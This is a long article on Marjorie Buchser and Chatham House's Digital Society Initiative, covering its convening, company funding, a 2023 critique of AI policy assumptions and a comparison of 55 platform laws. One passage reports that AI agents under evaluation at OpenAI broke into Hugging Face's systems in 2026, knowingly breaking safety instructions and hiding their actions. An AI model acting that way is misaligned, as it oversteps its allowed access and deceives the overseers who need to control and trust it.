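# Marjorie Buchser and the early AI work of Chatham House's Digital Society Initiative

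## Marjorie Buchser, the initiative and its work with technology companies

Marjorie Buchser set up and led the Digital Society Initiative (DSI), the first research programme on technology policy at Chatham House, the international affairs institute in London. The initiative began in 2018 and worked on artificial intelligence (AI), data flows and the rules for online platforms. In its early years, it did much of this work through meetings that technology companies regularly attended. Several of these companies also gave the institute money.

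Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, dates from 1920. It received a Royal Charter in 1926 and registered as a charity in 1962, according to the accounts of Chatham House (2022). It is a think tank that employs researchers to study public problems and tries to bring their conclusions to decision-makers. It has no government subsidy or large endowment, so it relies on membership fees, donations, events and project grants. Individuals, companies, embassies, universities and charities can join, and the members elect the Council that governs the institute.

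Besides research, the institute works mainly by convening, the think-tank term for bringing officials, companies, researchers and campaigners together to talk. Officials can hear how a company expects a new rule to work, the company can hear objections to its product, and researchers can find out what to study next. Some of these meetings are public. Others take place under the Chatham House Rule, which Chatham House's *Annual Review 2017/18* (2018) describes as allowing participants to use what they hear but not to reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or of anyone else present. The Rule makes it easier for officials and executives to be candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking who argued what, which matters when the subject is a company's own conduct.

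### Buchser's career and titles

Buchser holds master's degrees in political and social subjects from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich and the University of Lausanne. From 2009 to 2015 she worked at the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, where she led digital innovation projects and managed the Technology Pioneer Programme. From 2015 to 2016 she was a senior strategist at Purpose, an agency that designs campaigns on social causes. The dates come from her Chatham House staff biography, *Marjorie Buchser*, which also mentions her work, apparently unpaid, advising Democracy Club, a non-partisan group that tries to improve democracy through digital tools and transparency.

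Sources give different titles for Buchser at Chatham House. In mid-2018 Chatham House listed her as Strategy Lead at the Hoffmann Centre for Sustainable Resource Economy, its in-house centre on the use of natural resources. A year later, the staff list in Chatham House's *Annual Review 2018/19* placed her in the director's office as "Head, Innovation Partnerships and Digital Society Initiative". The OECD's *Marjorie Buchser* profile uses almost the same wording and lists her as an observer in the organisation's network of AI experts. But a biography published by the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum (IGF 2025) lists her as the programme's "Executive Director from 2018". She probably ran the DSI from the start and received the more senior title later, which the 2025 biography then applied to the whole period. The 2019 staff list should be given more weight on this point because it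 is closer to the events.

IGF also credits her with leading work on the Sustainability Accelerator, which Chatham House launched with a £10 million gift from the MAVA Foundation. That project grew out of the Hoffmann Centre, according to Chatham House's *Impact report 2020–21* (2021), so it continued her work from before the DSI.

None of these biographies gives the date she stepped down as executive director. By 2025 she was a senior consultant at UNESCO, the UN's culture and education agency, working on its guidelines for governing digital platforms. She remained connected to Chatham House as a senior adviser and associate fellow, though the institute's own biography lists her as a consulting fellow. Her old team has a new name and a new director, Alex Krasodomski. Chatham House's biography of the new director, *Alex Krasodomski*, does not date the handover either.

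### How the initiative began

Chatham House was publishing on AI before the DSI had any staff. Its report *Disruption Anticipated*, published on 14 June 2018, covers the effects of AI on international affairs over the following 10 to 15 years. It divides the uses of AI in policymaking into three roles. In an analytical role, a system sorts information for people, for instance by monitoring the sensors that check whether a state is keeping to a treaty. In a predictive role, it forecasts what a policy would lead to. In an operational role, it acts in the physical world, as an autonomous vehicle or weapon does. The report predicts modest effects from analytical uses. It suggests that predictive uses could open a gap in power between states that had trusted forecasting systems and states that had not, and describes operational uses as unlikely to arrive fully in the near term.

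Three contributors each covered one field. Missy Cummings, writing on the military, thought truly autonomous weapons were some way off, but saw leadership shifting from traditional defence firms to commercial technology companies. Heather Roff, writing on human security, distinguished data, which machines sort well, from knowledge, which people handle better. She wanted early steps to keep access to the technology equal. Kenn Cukier expected AI to create a great deal of wealth without distributing it more evenly.

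The report's general forecast has held up poorly. It called the AI of 2018 "somewhat mundane" and considered it very likely to stay so for the foreseeable future. In mid-2023 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said at *Global AI Governance*, a Chatham House members' event, that the newest models could do far more than people had expected by that year. Cummings's point about commercial companies has held up much better. It is also a fair argument for the DSI's later work, since a foreign policy institute needs to talk to companies if they are the ones making the decisions.

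The DSI did not produce the report, though. Its topics belonged to the institute's established fields of security and economics, and Chatham House's staff list that summer did not include the DSI. The best evidence for when the DSI began comes from Robin Niblett, then the institute's director, who opened Chatham House's *Technology and Diplomacy in the Digital Age* on the eve of the British general election of December 2019. He told the audience that the institute had set up the DSI "about a year and a half ago", which suggests mid-2018, and that Buchser ran it. He added that Chatham House had worked on technology for years across all its research areas, so the DSI was "first" only in that it worked solely on technology policy.

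Chatham House said the initiative's purpose was to bring together policymakers, technologists and industry leaders to "forge a community of action" and produce policy recommendations. It named three areas of interest: inclusive governance of technology, sustainable and equitable growth, and emerging threats to human safety. These areas were very broad, and the DSI spent part of its first year narrowing them. It held what it called community meetings, which it said were meant to advise on its direction and find research topics. One, on "Technology, Society and Ethics", brought European policymakers together with leading technology companies and members of the institute's Commission on Democracy and Technology. Another, on the "splinternet", the possible break-up of the internet along national lines, was held in Menlo Park, California, with the office of Denmark's technology ambassador.

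The initiative was small. Two people appear under the DSI in the director's office on the 2019 staff list, Buchser and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who held a part-time outside post as an associate fellow. A third person, Jennifer Zhu Scott, was an associate fellow shared with the Asia-Pacific Programme. Russell spoke at the institute's London Conference in a debate on governance and accountability in technological disruption. The multidisciplinary research team mentioned in Buchser's later biography must have come afterwards.

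The December 2019 event is a good example of this kind of convening. Niblett's panel consisted of Casper Klynge, the Danish technology ambassador; Liane Saunders, director of strategy at the British Foreign Office; Tiina Intelmann, the Estonian ambassador in London; and Ashish Jaiman, who worked on Microsoft's programme for defending elections and democracy. Niblett explained Microsoft's place by joking that business had to be at the table because otherwise "you would be on the menu". Buchser was at the front of the audience.

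Klynge had assumed that the Chatham House Rule applied, but he spoke bluntly even after learning that the meeting was on the record. He joked that working near the Taliban in Helmand had been good preparation for dealing with big technology companies, and said that governments had to demand that the companies take responsibility for their effects on society. Niblett countered by asking whether these firms weren't already opening offices in Washington and becoming ordinary multinationals, which would make an embassy in Silicon Valley a passing phase. Klynge disagreed because he thought a company like Google, which sells advertising, runs a search engine, and works on healthcare and self-driving cars, affects a society more widely than an oil company does.

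Saunders made the evening's most useful argument for an initiative like Buchser's when she said that governments should start talking to companies while a technology is still in development, well before anyone sees a need to regulate it. She cited a specialist who had admitted that the people setting up the early social media platforms worried about criminals but gave much less thought to hostile states. Someone with a national security background would probably have raised the risk from hostile states.

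A transcript like this is good evidence of who attended and what they argued, but not of whether the discussion changed what the Foreign Office or Microsoft did. Showing that would require a minister or a company citing the discussion, or a draft rule that changed after it. Chatham House's accounts of the DSI's first-year meetings list participants and themes but include no such evidence.

### Joining the Partnership on AI

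On 24 September 2019 Chatham House joined the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups that works on good practice in AI. Partnership on AI's *New Partners To Bolster Perspective For Responsible AI* (2019) announced 11 new partners, including the Mozilla Foundation, the accountancy firm EY and the Canadian public broadcaster, bringing the total to 100 organisations in 12 countries. In its entry Chatham House said it brought "policy and technology communities" together to reach a common understanding. It described the DSI in similar terms.

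The announcement does not confirm that Buchser represented the institute there, although that is a natural assumption. Six of the 11 partners supplied a comment from a named person, but Chatham House supplied only a description of itself.

Several of those comments were about a problem that the institute soon had to deal with too. Nigel Duffy, who led EY's work on AI, complained that people talked plenty about unethical AI but too little about how to turn their concern into practice. Jeremy Silver of Digital Catapult, a British innovation centre, said responsible AI was important but very hard to implement. By 2019 many developers had published ethical principles, but outsiders could not easily tell whether a developer was following them.

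### The project with Google

That gap is the stated reason for the project described in Chatham House's *Responsible AI and Society*. "Responsible AI" is a loose term for developers' practices meant to limit the harm their systems do. Chatham House argued that measuring the effects of AI is a democratic requirement, and that people outside the industry are "often ill-equipped" to judge whether a developer's actions match its principles. The project would hold a public debate about what responsible AI looks like in practice and give different groups a place to comment on its development. It concentrated on AI's effect on online information. Google cooperated in the project and supported it financially, together with the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar.

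Chatham House presented the project under the institute's name. The DSI took part in this line of work through its Responsible AI Taskforce, which had a title similar to the project's. According to a Chatham House author note, the taskforce's members included Arthur Gwagwa, a research fellow at Utrecht University who works on AI governance and on the perspectives of under-represented groups, including indigenous groups in Africa. In 2023 a taskforce, presumably the same one, joined a public consultation led by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese civil society group known for online participation. OpenAI funded the consultation through a grant scheme for democratic input into AI, and the organisers hoped to take the participants' views to the AI summit that Britain was hosting that autumn.

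Two public outputs of the Google project have clear dates. The first was *Developing AI responsibly*, an hour-long online panel for members on 28 September 2022. Chatham House stated in the invitation that it had timed the panel to coincide with Search On '22, Google's event for announcing new search products. The panel was to reflect on the latest advances in AI, explore what had led to them, and consider responsible approaches for the future. The invitation did not name anyone on the "expert panel", and the event page has no recording, so there is no way to tell how hard anyone pressed Google.

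The second output, Chatham House's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), is a three-minute explainer video dated 5 July 2023. Its five named speakers are Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office, the computer scientist Wendy Hall, Milly Zimeta, Carl Miller and James Manyika, then a senior vice-president at Google. They discuss the technology's power, benefits and risks, and the case for regulating it. The web page gives job titles only for Hicks and Hall, so readers can learn from it that Google was cooperating in the project but not that Manyika worked there.

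Three minutes divided among five people can introduce the subject but can't do much to help a reader judge whether a given developer is keeping its promises. Neither output included a test or checklist for that purpose. The institute was more critical in a research paper of the same year on common assumptions about AI.

Buchser appears as the organiser in the material on all these events. The panellists made the arguments, which are not evidence of her own opinions.

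### Company money and independence

The obvious worry about the project is that Google was helping to pay for a debate about companies like Google. A funder can influence a debate without censoring anyone, through its subject, date and guest list, and the 2022 panel was openly timed to fit Google's calendar. The project also focused on online information systems, which are Google's main business. The people it set out to help, those who could not judge a developer's conduct for themselves, would be learning to do so in a forum that a developer had helped to arrange.

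The institute's finances give the worry some weight, because they gave it a reason to keep its project funders content, whether or not it acted on it. In the year to March 2023 companies were the largest source of its research money. Their research funding made up 28 per cent of total income and corporate membership another 10 per cent, according to Chatham House's *Annual review 2022/23* (2023). Together these came to about £7.6 million of its £20.1 million income, from banks, oil companies and many others as well as technology firms. The institute ran a deficit of £836,000 that year before movements in its long-term funds, and its unrestricted reserves, which it could spend as it liked, were down to £150,000. Its treasurer warned that work tied to particular grants had grown faster than unrestricted income.

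In Chatham House's defence, it disclosed the funding. The project page names both funders, and the event page mentions the Google launch. It also publishes yearly lists of supporters. The March 2019 list includes Microsoft, Huawei and DeepMind Ethics & Society, the ethics unit of Google's AI laboratory. The March 2023 list includes Microsoft, the Omidyar Network and Meta, which supported the DSI's comparison of platform laws. But the lists don't give amounts, and Google is missing from the research and event supporters in 2023, although the institute credits it on the project page. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as a payment made in another year, but a reader who checked only those lists would miss the connection.

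The institute can also point to its mixed panels, where company speakers face people with other interests. How well this works depends on the panel, as two 2023 events with Microsoft speakers show. Both were general Chatham House members' events, and nothing ties them to the DSI. The audience heard several reasonable objections to Microsoft's position at *Who Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, where Julie Brill, the company's chief privacy officer, spoke alongside Stephen Almond of the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, and Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Brill described what language models could do for doctors, pupils and programmers. The chair, John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*, suggested that taking medical advice from a chatbot was a very bad idea, and Brill agreed that she would not use it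 as an example. Almond pointed out that his office had fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI £7.5 million, and wanted to discuss how AI should adapt to regulation. Kind said that Brill's account of a promising but error-prone tool would suit a research laboratory, but Microsoft had already released it to the public.

Chatham House held the other event, on global AI governance, in partnership with Microsoft and the Tony Blair Institute. The three panellists were Brad Smith and Tony Blair, both from the partner organisations, and the technology entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox. Lane Fox did call the current technology "very patchy", with apologies to Smith, but the panel included no regulator or campaign group. Niblett's successor as director, Bronwen Maddox, thanked Microsoft for working with the institute on "many questions of research and convening" ahead of the British summit. The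 panel was much less searching than the other one Chatham House held with Microsoft. The defence can't be tested for the Google panel of 2022 because no names were published.

Chatham House says that it relies on "a diverse breadth of financial support" to sustain its independence. This is sensible for an institute that covers everything from Libya to cement, since no single funder can threaten the whole. It protects a technology programme less well, because Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI compete with one another but share an interest in how governments regulate AI. Adding a second or third of them as a supporter does not balance the first. Money from outside the industry, such as the Omidyar Network's funding for this project, does more to protect independence. Chatham House does not state in its description of the project how much of the budget the Omidyar Network covered, or what say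 either funder had over topics and speakers.

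## The 2023 critique of common assumptions in AI policy

In April 2023, while the institute's project with Google was still running, the DSI published a research paper that was much more critical of the technology industry. In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, Arthur Holland Michel (2023) argued that governments were basing AI policy on four beliefs they often repeated but rarely checked: that AI is intelligent, that more data would make it better, that its development is a race among states, and that AI itself would be ethical. In his view, these beliefs mostly served a small group of powerful interests, and policy based on them could harm people who had little say in it.

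Holland Michel was a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, and had earlier worked for the UN's disarmament research institute. Buchser is not an author of the paper, but he thanks her, Yasmin Afina and Rowan Wilkinson for "attentive support and guidance". Chatham House adds its usual notice that the opinions are the author's own. The paper is therefore good evidence of what Buchser's team was willing to publish but weak evidence of her own views. The acknowledgements do not name a funder.

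Holland Michel reviewed national AI strategies, other policy documents, bills, technical research and critical commentary. He also drew on one online meeting of experts, which Chatham House hosted on 2 March 2022, almost nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, and he doesn't separate what he learned there from what he read. His footnotes quote the strategies, so readers can check what countries such as Poland and Saudi Arabia wrote. But he doesn't say how many documents he read, how he chose them, or what share of them contain each belief. He picked these four beliefs because they had gone "particularly unchallenged" and because he could show how each might lead to harm. This is a reasonable way to find bad arguments in official documents, but it can't show how common they are.

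### The four assumptions

Many strategies define AI as computer technology that can do tasks that ordinarily need human intelligence. Holland Michel objects that this definition has no upper limit, so it covers machines that may not exist for years, if ever, and encourages ministers to treat AI as a new electricity. He counters that the AI of the time had only imitated "narrow facets of human intelligence in certain narrow tasks".

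His best evidence comes from fields where developers had already spent heavily. Companies had put hundreds of billions of dollars into self-driving vehicles without deploying them at scale, and Uber had given up its self-driving division in 2020. Medical AI had produced small gains, and studies found that most AI tools for COVID-19 had fallen short of expectations. He accepts that computers had beaten people at chess and go and had helped to design proteins, but says those successes prove little about the physical world or about uses where mistakes endanger people.

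Holland Michel warns that officials will treat hoped-for benefits as if they were as well established as the harms. Ireland's strategy, for example, noted both that risk-assessment algorithms could make bail and sentencing decisions more consistent and that they had implications for human rights, though he points out that there was ample proof of the harms and only uneven evidence of the benefits. Poland's strategy even proposed adding an AI requirement to the specifications of other publicly funded investments. He also finds that the official plans of the United Arab Emirates, and apparently an Australian government paper, used a forecast by the accountancy firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. A poor country that trusted such numbers might spend too little on sanitation or public health.

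Holland Michel counters that collecting more data does not always help and always carries risks. A diagnostic system needs records that match the patients it will serve, and even records from another hospital in the same country may make it worse. Populations also change, so a good dataset becomes outdated. His strongest example of the risks is a set of images of more than 100,000 "celebrities", many of them journalists, that Microsoft had made public. The company took it down after it emerged that several firms building surveillance technology had used it, but copies of a dataset that has spread this widely can't be recalled. National data stores worry him more, because a later government can drop the privacy rules under which an earlier one collected the data, or can outlaw something the data reveal, such as seeking an abortion. Governments that believe AI needs as much data as possible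 have a reason to resist privacy law. One think tank had already urged the US Congress not to let privacy legislation limit the collection of data for AI.

He accepts that a company can profit from being first to market, but doubts that the same is true of states. More AI does not guarantee a strategic advantage if the AI is unreliable, and the fear of falling behind gives a government an excuse to exempt projects from safety rules. Saudi Arabia aimed to enact "the most welcoming legislation" for AI, and France's strategy proposed temporarily lifting some regulatory constraints.

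The most original part of this chapter is about the indexes that rank countries by their readiness for AI. Poland had made it an official goal to reach the top ten in one of them. Holland Michel shows that such a ranking might mean little. The index by the consultancy Oxford Insights gave having an AI strategy the same weight as the national rate of internet use, and took seven of its ten indicators from other indexes. Other rankings used LinkedIn users' self-reported skills. He would rather measure the rule of law, press freedom, economic equality and the openness of institutions, which he argues show whether a country can use AI for the common good.

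The fourth counterpoint is that nobody can make AI ethical by technical means alone. Developers can reduce bias in a system but not remove it, because data never match the world perfectly. At the time, they had no reliable way to explain the decisions of the best-performing models, and no finite set of tests could reveal every way a system might fail. Outside audits might help, but companies had little obligation to change anything after a bad audit. Holland Michel therefore focuses on the software's owner rather than the software. Buying a fair algorithm won't make a predatory lender treat borrowers fairly, and a state that denies some citizens equal rights is badly placed to run fair public services with AI. If officials believe that engineers can make AI ethical, they will approve systems for organisations that should not have them.

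This argument is persuasive about particular organisations, but he goes too far in suggesting that truly ethical AI may be impossible without a more ethical society. Regulators cannot wait for such a society, and the claim does not help them choose between a bad system and a tolerable one.

### The recommendations and the six-question audit

Most of Holland Michel's recommendations concern how policymakers think. They should say when a policy relies on an assumption, ask whose interests it serves, look for alternatives and rehearse the worst outcomes. He also recommends the broader measures of national readiness described above. The only new procedure he proposes is an ex ante audit, an assessment of a system's risks and benefits before anyone builds it. A state would carry out the audit, perhaps through an independent body, when deciding whether to use AI in government or fund a company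 to develop a new application.

He mentions welfare-fraud detection several times and cites a Dutch court's 2020 ruling that a welfare surveillance system violated human rights, but he doesn't apply the audit to an example. Suppose a ministry wants software to find suspicious claims among 100,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 are cheating. The software would catch 80 per cent of the cheats and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the honest claimants. These invented figures are enough to show how his six questions work.

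1. What net benefit can the ministry expect from technology that already exists? The software would flag 800 cheats and 4,950 honest people, so about six in every seven people flagged would be innocent. The benefit is the money recovered from the 800, minus the cost of investigating all 5,750. The ministry may not count on a better model arriving later.
2. What are the risks, both from failure and from side effects? A failure means a false accusation, and perhaps a family without income during the investigation. As a side effect, the ministry would have to combine sensitive records that thieves or a later government could abuse.
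3. Is the organisation able to build and run a safe, fair and accountable system? A ministry that already struggles to give claimants reasons for its decisions would do badly here, however good the software was.
4. Can it monitor the system and answer for effects that it did not foresee? It would need to check regularly whether false flags fell more heavily on some groups, and somebody would need the authority to switch the system off.
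5. Do the ethical problems have known solutions? Past fraud records reflect whom investigators chose to investigate, and no technique fully removes that bias.
6. Could a method without AI do the same job at less risk? Random checks and clearer application forms might prevent much of the loss without a new store of personal data.

On these figures, the ministry should try the random checks first. A detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of honest claimants would accuse 99 of them instead of 4,950. That would greatly change the answer to the first question, but not to the third and fourth, because they concern the ministry.

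Holland Michel sets no pass mark for the audit, so two assessors could agree on all six answers and still disagree about whether to go ahead. The audit is also meant to weigh risk against benefit, which contradicts his earlier argument that doing so is misleading because a gain in efficiency is "in no way comparable" to a wrongful accusation. As he acknowledges in a footnote, the idea wasn't new, since the European Union's draft AI law already included prior assessments for high-risk systems.

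A bigger problem is that the audit suits a system with one purpose that a state is buying or funding. The proposal would not require an audit from a company that trains a general-purpose model with its own money, and such a company could hardly complete one because it doesn't know how all its customers will use the model.

### The paper's view of AI, three years later

The claim that AI imitates only narrow facets of intelligence no longer holds. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement, but the model found a better one. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the gain is about one per cent more pairs each time the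 number of points doubles, whereas Erdős had expected virtually none.

The method matters more here than the size of the gain. The model took its tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field. It kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer number system at each step. The more obvious way to extend Erdős's grid, taking ever larger pieces of one richer number system, leads back to his old limit. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues) verified and shortened the proof. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended a human version to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. Thomas Bloom was more reserved, because the proof supplied no new geometric tools. OpenAI described the system as a general-purpose reasoning model, not a specialised mathematics program, and it is hard to call its proof the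 imitation of a narrow facet of anything.

Holland Michel wrote that AI would undeniably succeed one day where it was then failing, and that breakthroughs might be close. But his audit excludes any benefit that depends on a breakthrough not yet made. In April 2023, an assessor following that rule would have given no credit to a system meant to solve famous open problems. The rule still makes sense for a ministry buying software to use next year, but it is much less suitable for research funding, which is often meant to produce the breakthrough.

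His related point about unpredictable failures has held up better. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to answer correctly on every repeated attempt and every close variant of a question, the average fell to 85.8 per cent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers. The results show that a model can answer a question correctly and then miss a nearly identical one, which would matter a great deal in a system that decides whom to investigate. The scores do not show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

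Results on other vision tests are mixed. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the best score for recognising text in images was only 45.3 per cent. But in *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6 per cent of questions about which objects were near others, compared with 71.3 per cent for people. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions. Still, the division between mental tasks that AI can do and perceptual tasks that it can't no longer holds.

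The four counterpoints depend on the outdated claim to different degrees. The first does little more than state it, but its advice to demand evidence for each use still holds, since success at mathematics doesn't prove that a model can read a scanned form reliably.

The argument about data mostly holds without it. A leaked medical record does the same damage however capable the model trained on it is. But better AI raises the possible benefit of collecting data, so the benefits may now outweigh the risks for some projects that Holland Michel would have rejected.

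He gave two arguments against the AI race. He doubted that more AI would bring a strategic advantage, because AI kept failing at critical functions. That reason is now much weaker. He also warned that competition tempts governments to relax safety rules. This warning doesn't depend on AI being weak and, if anything, matters more when the systems are powerful.

The part of the ethical argument about organisations also stands without the technical part, which assumed that machines only mimic ethical reasoning and will fail when something unexpected happens. New evidence for Holland Michel's conclusion emerged in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's scientific panel on AI examined the case and found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break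 safety instructions and hide what they do, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Developers had failed to make their systems follow rules, as Holland Michel said they would, but he had not foreseen that the agents would be capable enough to get around the rules.

He had asked policymakers to plan for the worst, and his example was a policy that would lose money if AI stopped improving. The paper offers much less to a government worried that AI will improve too fast. He should have followed his own first recommendation by treating the limits of AI as another assumption and considering what would follow if it was wrong.

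### Afina's comment on regulation

Two months later Chatham House published a short comment by Yasmin Afina, one of the people Holland Michel had thanked. Afina (2023), in *AI governance must balance creativity with sensitivity*, compared how governments were starting to regulate AI. The EU was about to adopt a general law with a central AI Board. Britain and the United States preferred to work sector by sector and leave more to industry, and Britain particularly emphasized technical standards and other tools short of regulation. Because so much AI research took place in the United States, Afina worried that if American developers treated ethics and law as an afterthought, laboratories elsewhere might do the same.

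The comment contains two institutional proposals. One is oversight modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which controls the sale of medicines. Developers would release products in stages, with risk assessments before release and continuous auditing afterwards. This would fill part of the gap in Holland Michel's audit because it would cover companies' own products, including after release.

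The United States had not created such a regulator by September 2026, though the idea had entered mainstream politics. A bipartisan House bill in June would have required audits of four leading AI companies twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In July the White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). The administration was preparing a voluntary review of advanced models before release, but Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) noted doubts about how voluntary it would be.

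OpenAI itself then asked Congress for independent assessment and mandatory evaluation before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Within days, Stan (2026) described a draft bill that would let the government stop a release in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That power would bring the United States much closer to the FDA model than any voluntary review would, but the bill was still a draft in September.

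Afina's other proposal, for a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), has a clearer counterpart. The proposed body would tell states what scientists know about AI and propose responses. The UN General Assembly established its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and its first co-chairs are Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first UN dialogue on AI governance, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported. The UN traces the panel to an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact, and there is no sign that Afina's comment contributed to it.

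The panel also differs from what Afina described. Its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and governments have less control over it than over the IPCC. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the two bodies in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions and approve its summaries, and each cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year and works independently of governments, so it can keep up with the technology better, but it has less time for checking and less influence over the states it advises. Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the technology industry, but Oweke doubts that they can, because four of its 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies.

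## The comparison of 55 platform laws

Buchser was a co-author of the DSI's study of platform regulation, the laws that set duties for online services such as social networks. In *Towards a global approach to digital platform regulation*, Afina, Buchser and colleagues (2024) compared 55 laws and proposals from around the world and asked whether countries could agree on a common approach. They feared that without one, the internet could become a set of overlapping national internets, still open to everyone but crudely controlled.

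The other authors were Yasmin Afina, Alex Krasodomski, Nikki Sun and Rowan Wilkinson, who had worked on the study for Chatham House, and Jacqueline Rowe of Global Partners Digital, a company that works on human rights and technology. The six are listed alphabetically and nothing in the paper shows who did what, so its views can only be attributed to all of them together. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, supported the project.

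### How the authors compared the laws

The comparison covered only laws that set rules for how platforms moderate content, meaning how they find, remove or restrict what users post. It began with 137 candidates in 95 jurisdictions, as of October 2022, and excluded 82. Of these, 34 dealt with other subjects or other kinds of business, 16 were repealed or stalled, and 11 had no public text or reliable translation. The other 21 only protected platforms from liability for their users' posts. That left 55 texts from 41 jurisdictions: 35 in force, 11 bills and nine looser drafts.

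Because those 21 were dropped, the percentages describe laws that intervene in moderation, not the world's platform laws in general. One of the 21 was Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, and the final list contains no American law. The percentages are also shares of laws, not countries, and the EU and five of its member states supplied ten of the 55.

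Researchers answered the same 29 yes-or-no questions about each of the 55 laws, such as whether it imposes fines or requires platforms to publish their terms of service, for a total of 1,595 answers. They measured how alike two laws were with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions answered yes for both laws divided by the number answered yes for at least one.

If two laws have the same answer to 23 of 29 questions, 8 yes and 15 no, they agree on 79 per cent of answers. The Jaccard score excludes the 15 shared noes, so it is 8 divided by 14, or 57 per cent.

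The Jaccard score was a sensible choice, because the published percentages imply that the average law had a yes on only about ten of the 29 questions. Two laws with five yeses each and none in common would still agree on 19 answers, all of them noes, but their Jaccard score would be zero.

The authors entered the scores into Gephi, a program for drawing networks, which placed similar laws close together on a map. They then named five approaches in consultation with experts. They call these groups illustrative, and a law can belong to several or to none. The paper includes the questions and the list of laws but not the individual answers or the threshold for assigning a law to a group, so an outsider would have to code the laws again to check the result.

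### What the laws require

| Feature | Share of the 55 laws |
|---|---|
| Platforms must remove prohibited content once notified | 76% |
| Fines | 71% |
| Threat to restrict or block the platform | 51% |
| Duties covering content that is legal | 51% |
| Enforcement by an independent authority | 29% |
| Platforms must look for prohibited content themselves | 27% |
| Prison for platform employees | 22% |
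| Human rights risk assessment | 20% |
| Independent audit | 16% |
| Regular reports on advertising revenue | 4% |

Governments agreed much more about removing posts than about examining the systems that spread them. The paper expresses regret that so few laws address advertising revenue, which strongly influences how platforms work.

They call the harshest approach "strict custody". All ten regimes in this group threaten platform employees with prison, and eight cover lawful content. Mali's 2019 cybercrime law, for example, allows sentences of up to two years for the local staff of a service that does not comply. The authors expect such threats to make companies remove too much content.

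The nine "independent regulation" regimes give enforcement to a body separate from the government and protect free expression by limiting that body's powers. Under Ireland's online safety bill, a platform that thought a rule infringed too far on its users' freedom of expression could notify the regulator.

The largest group, with 17 regimes, is "user rights and capacities". These laws require measures such as complaints procedures, appeals and transparency reports, and usually fine companies that don't comply. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, for example, requires platforms to give users a way to report illegal content. According to the paper, this approach is the closest to one based on human rights.

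Five regimes follow "extensive platform monitoring", which requires platforms to search for forbidden material before anyone complains. The forbidden categories are often vague. Belarus's law, for example, covers "materials containing obscene words and expressions". Another five combine content rules with data localisation, a duty to keep users' data inside the country, which Turkey added for social networks in 2020. Localisation makes it easier for the authorities to identify a user whose post they object to. None of these five regimes has an independent regulator.

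The groups show what governments have written into law, but they can put very different countries together. New Zealand is in the strict custody group with Syria because a New Zealand court could imprison a person who controls a website and ignores an order to remove content. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, gave New Zealand 99 points out of 100 in 2021 and Syria 1. Russia's main information law is in three groups, including user rights. A law counts as having an appeals procedure whether or not anyone can win an appeal.

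The researchers acknowledge that they coded the text of each law, not its enforcement, and that they counted drafts and enacted laws alike, although 20 of the 55 were not in force. They also note that their questions reflect expertise in free expression more than in children's or minority rights, that translation tools may have caused errors, and that some bills had changed before publication. For instance, they coded Britain's Online Safety Bill as it stood in June 2022, before the government dropped its rules on legal but harmful content for adults.

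The paper also contains slips it does not mention. It says that 7 per cent of the 55 laws require local data storage, which is four laws, but it names five. It also says that most regimes have some requirement for proactive moderation, although its own figure is 27 per cent.

### Testing the findings in public

The team presented early results at two roundtables. The first, held online in November 2022 under the Chatham House Rule, focused on Latin America. The second was a public session in Addis Ababa on 1 December, at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. The session page, *Do Diverging Platform Regulations Risk an Open Internet?* (2022), lists Buchser first among the five organisers. Afina chaired the session, and Buchser is not among the speakers in the transcript.

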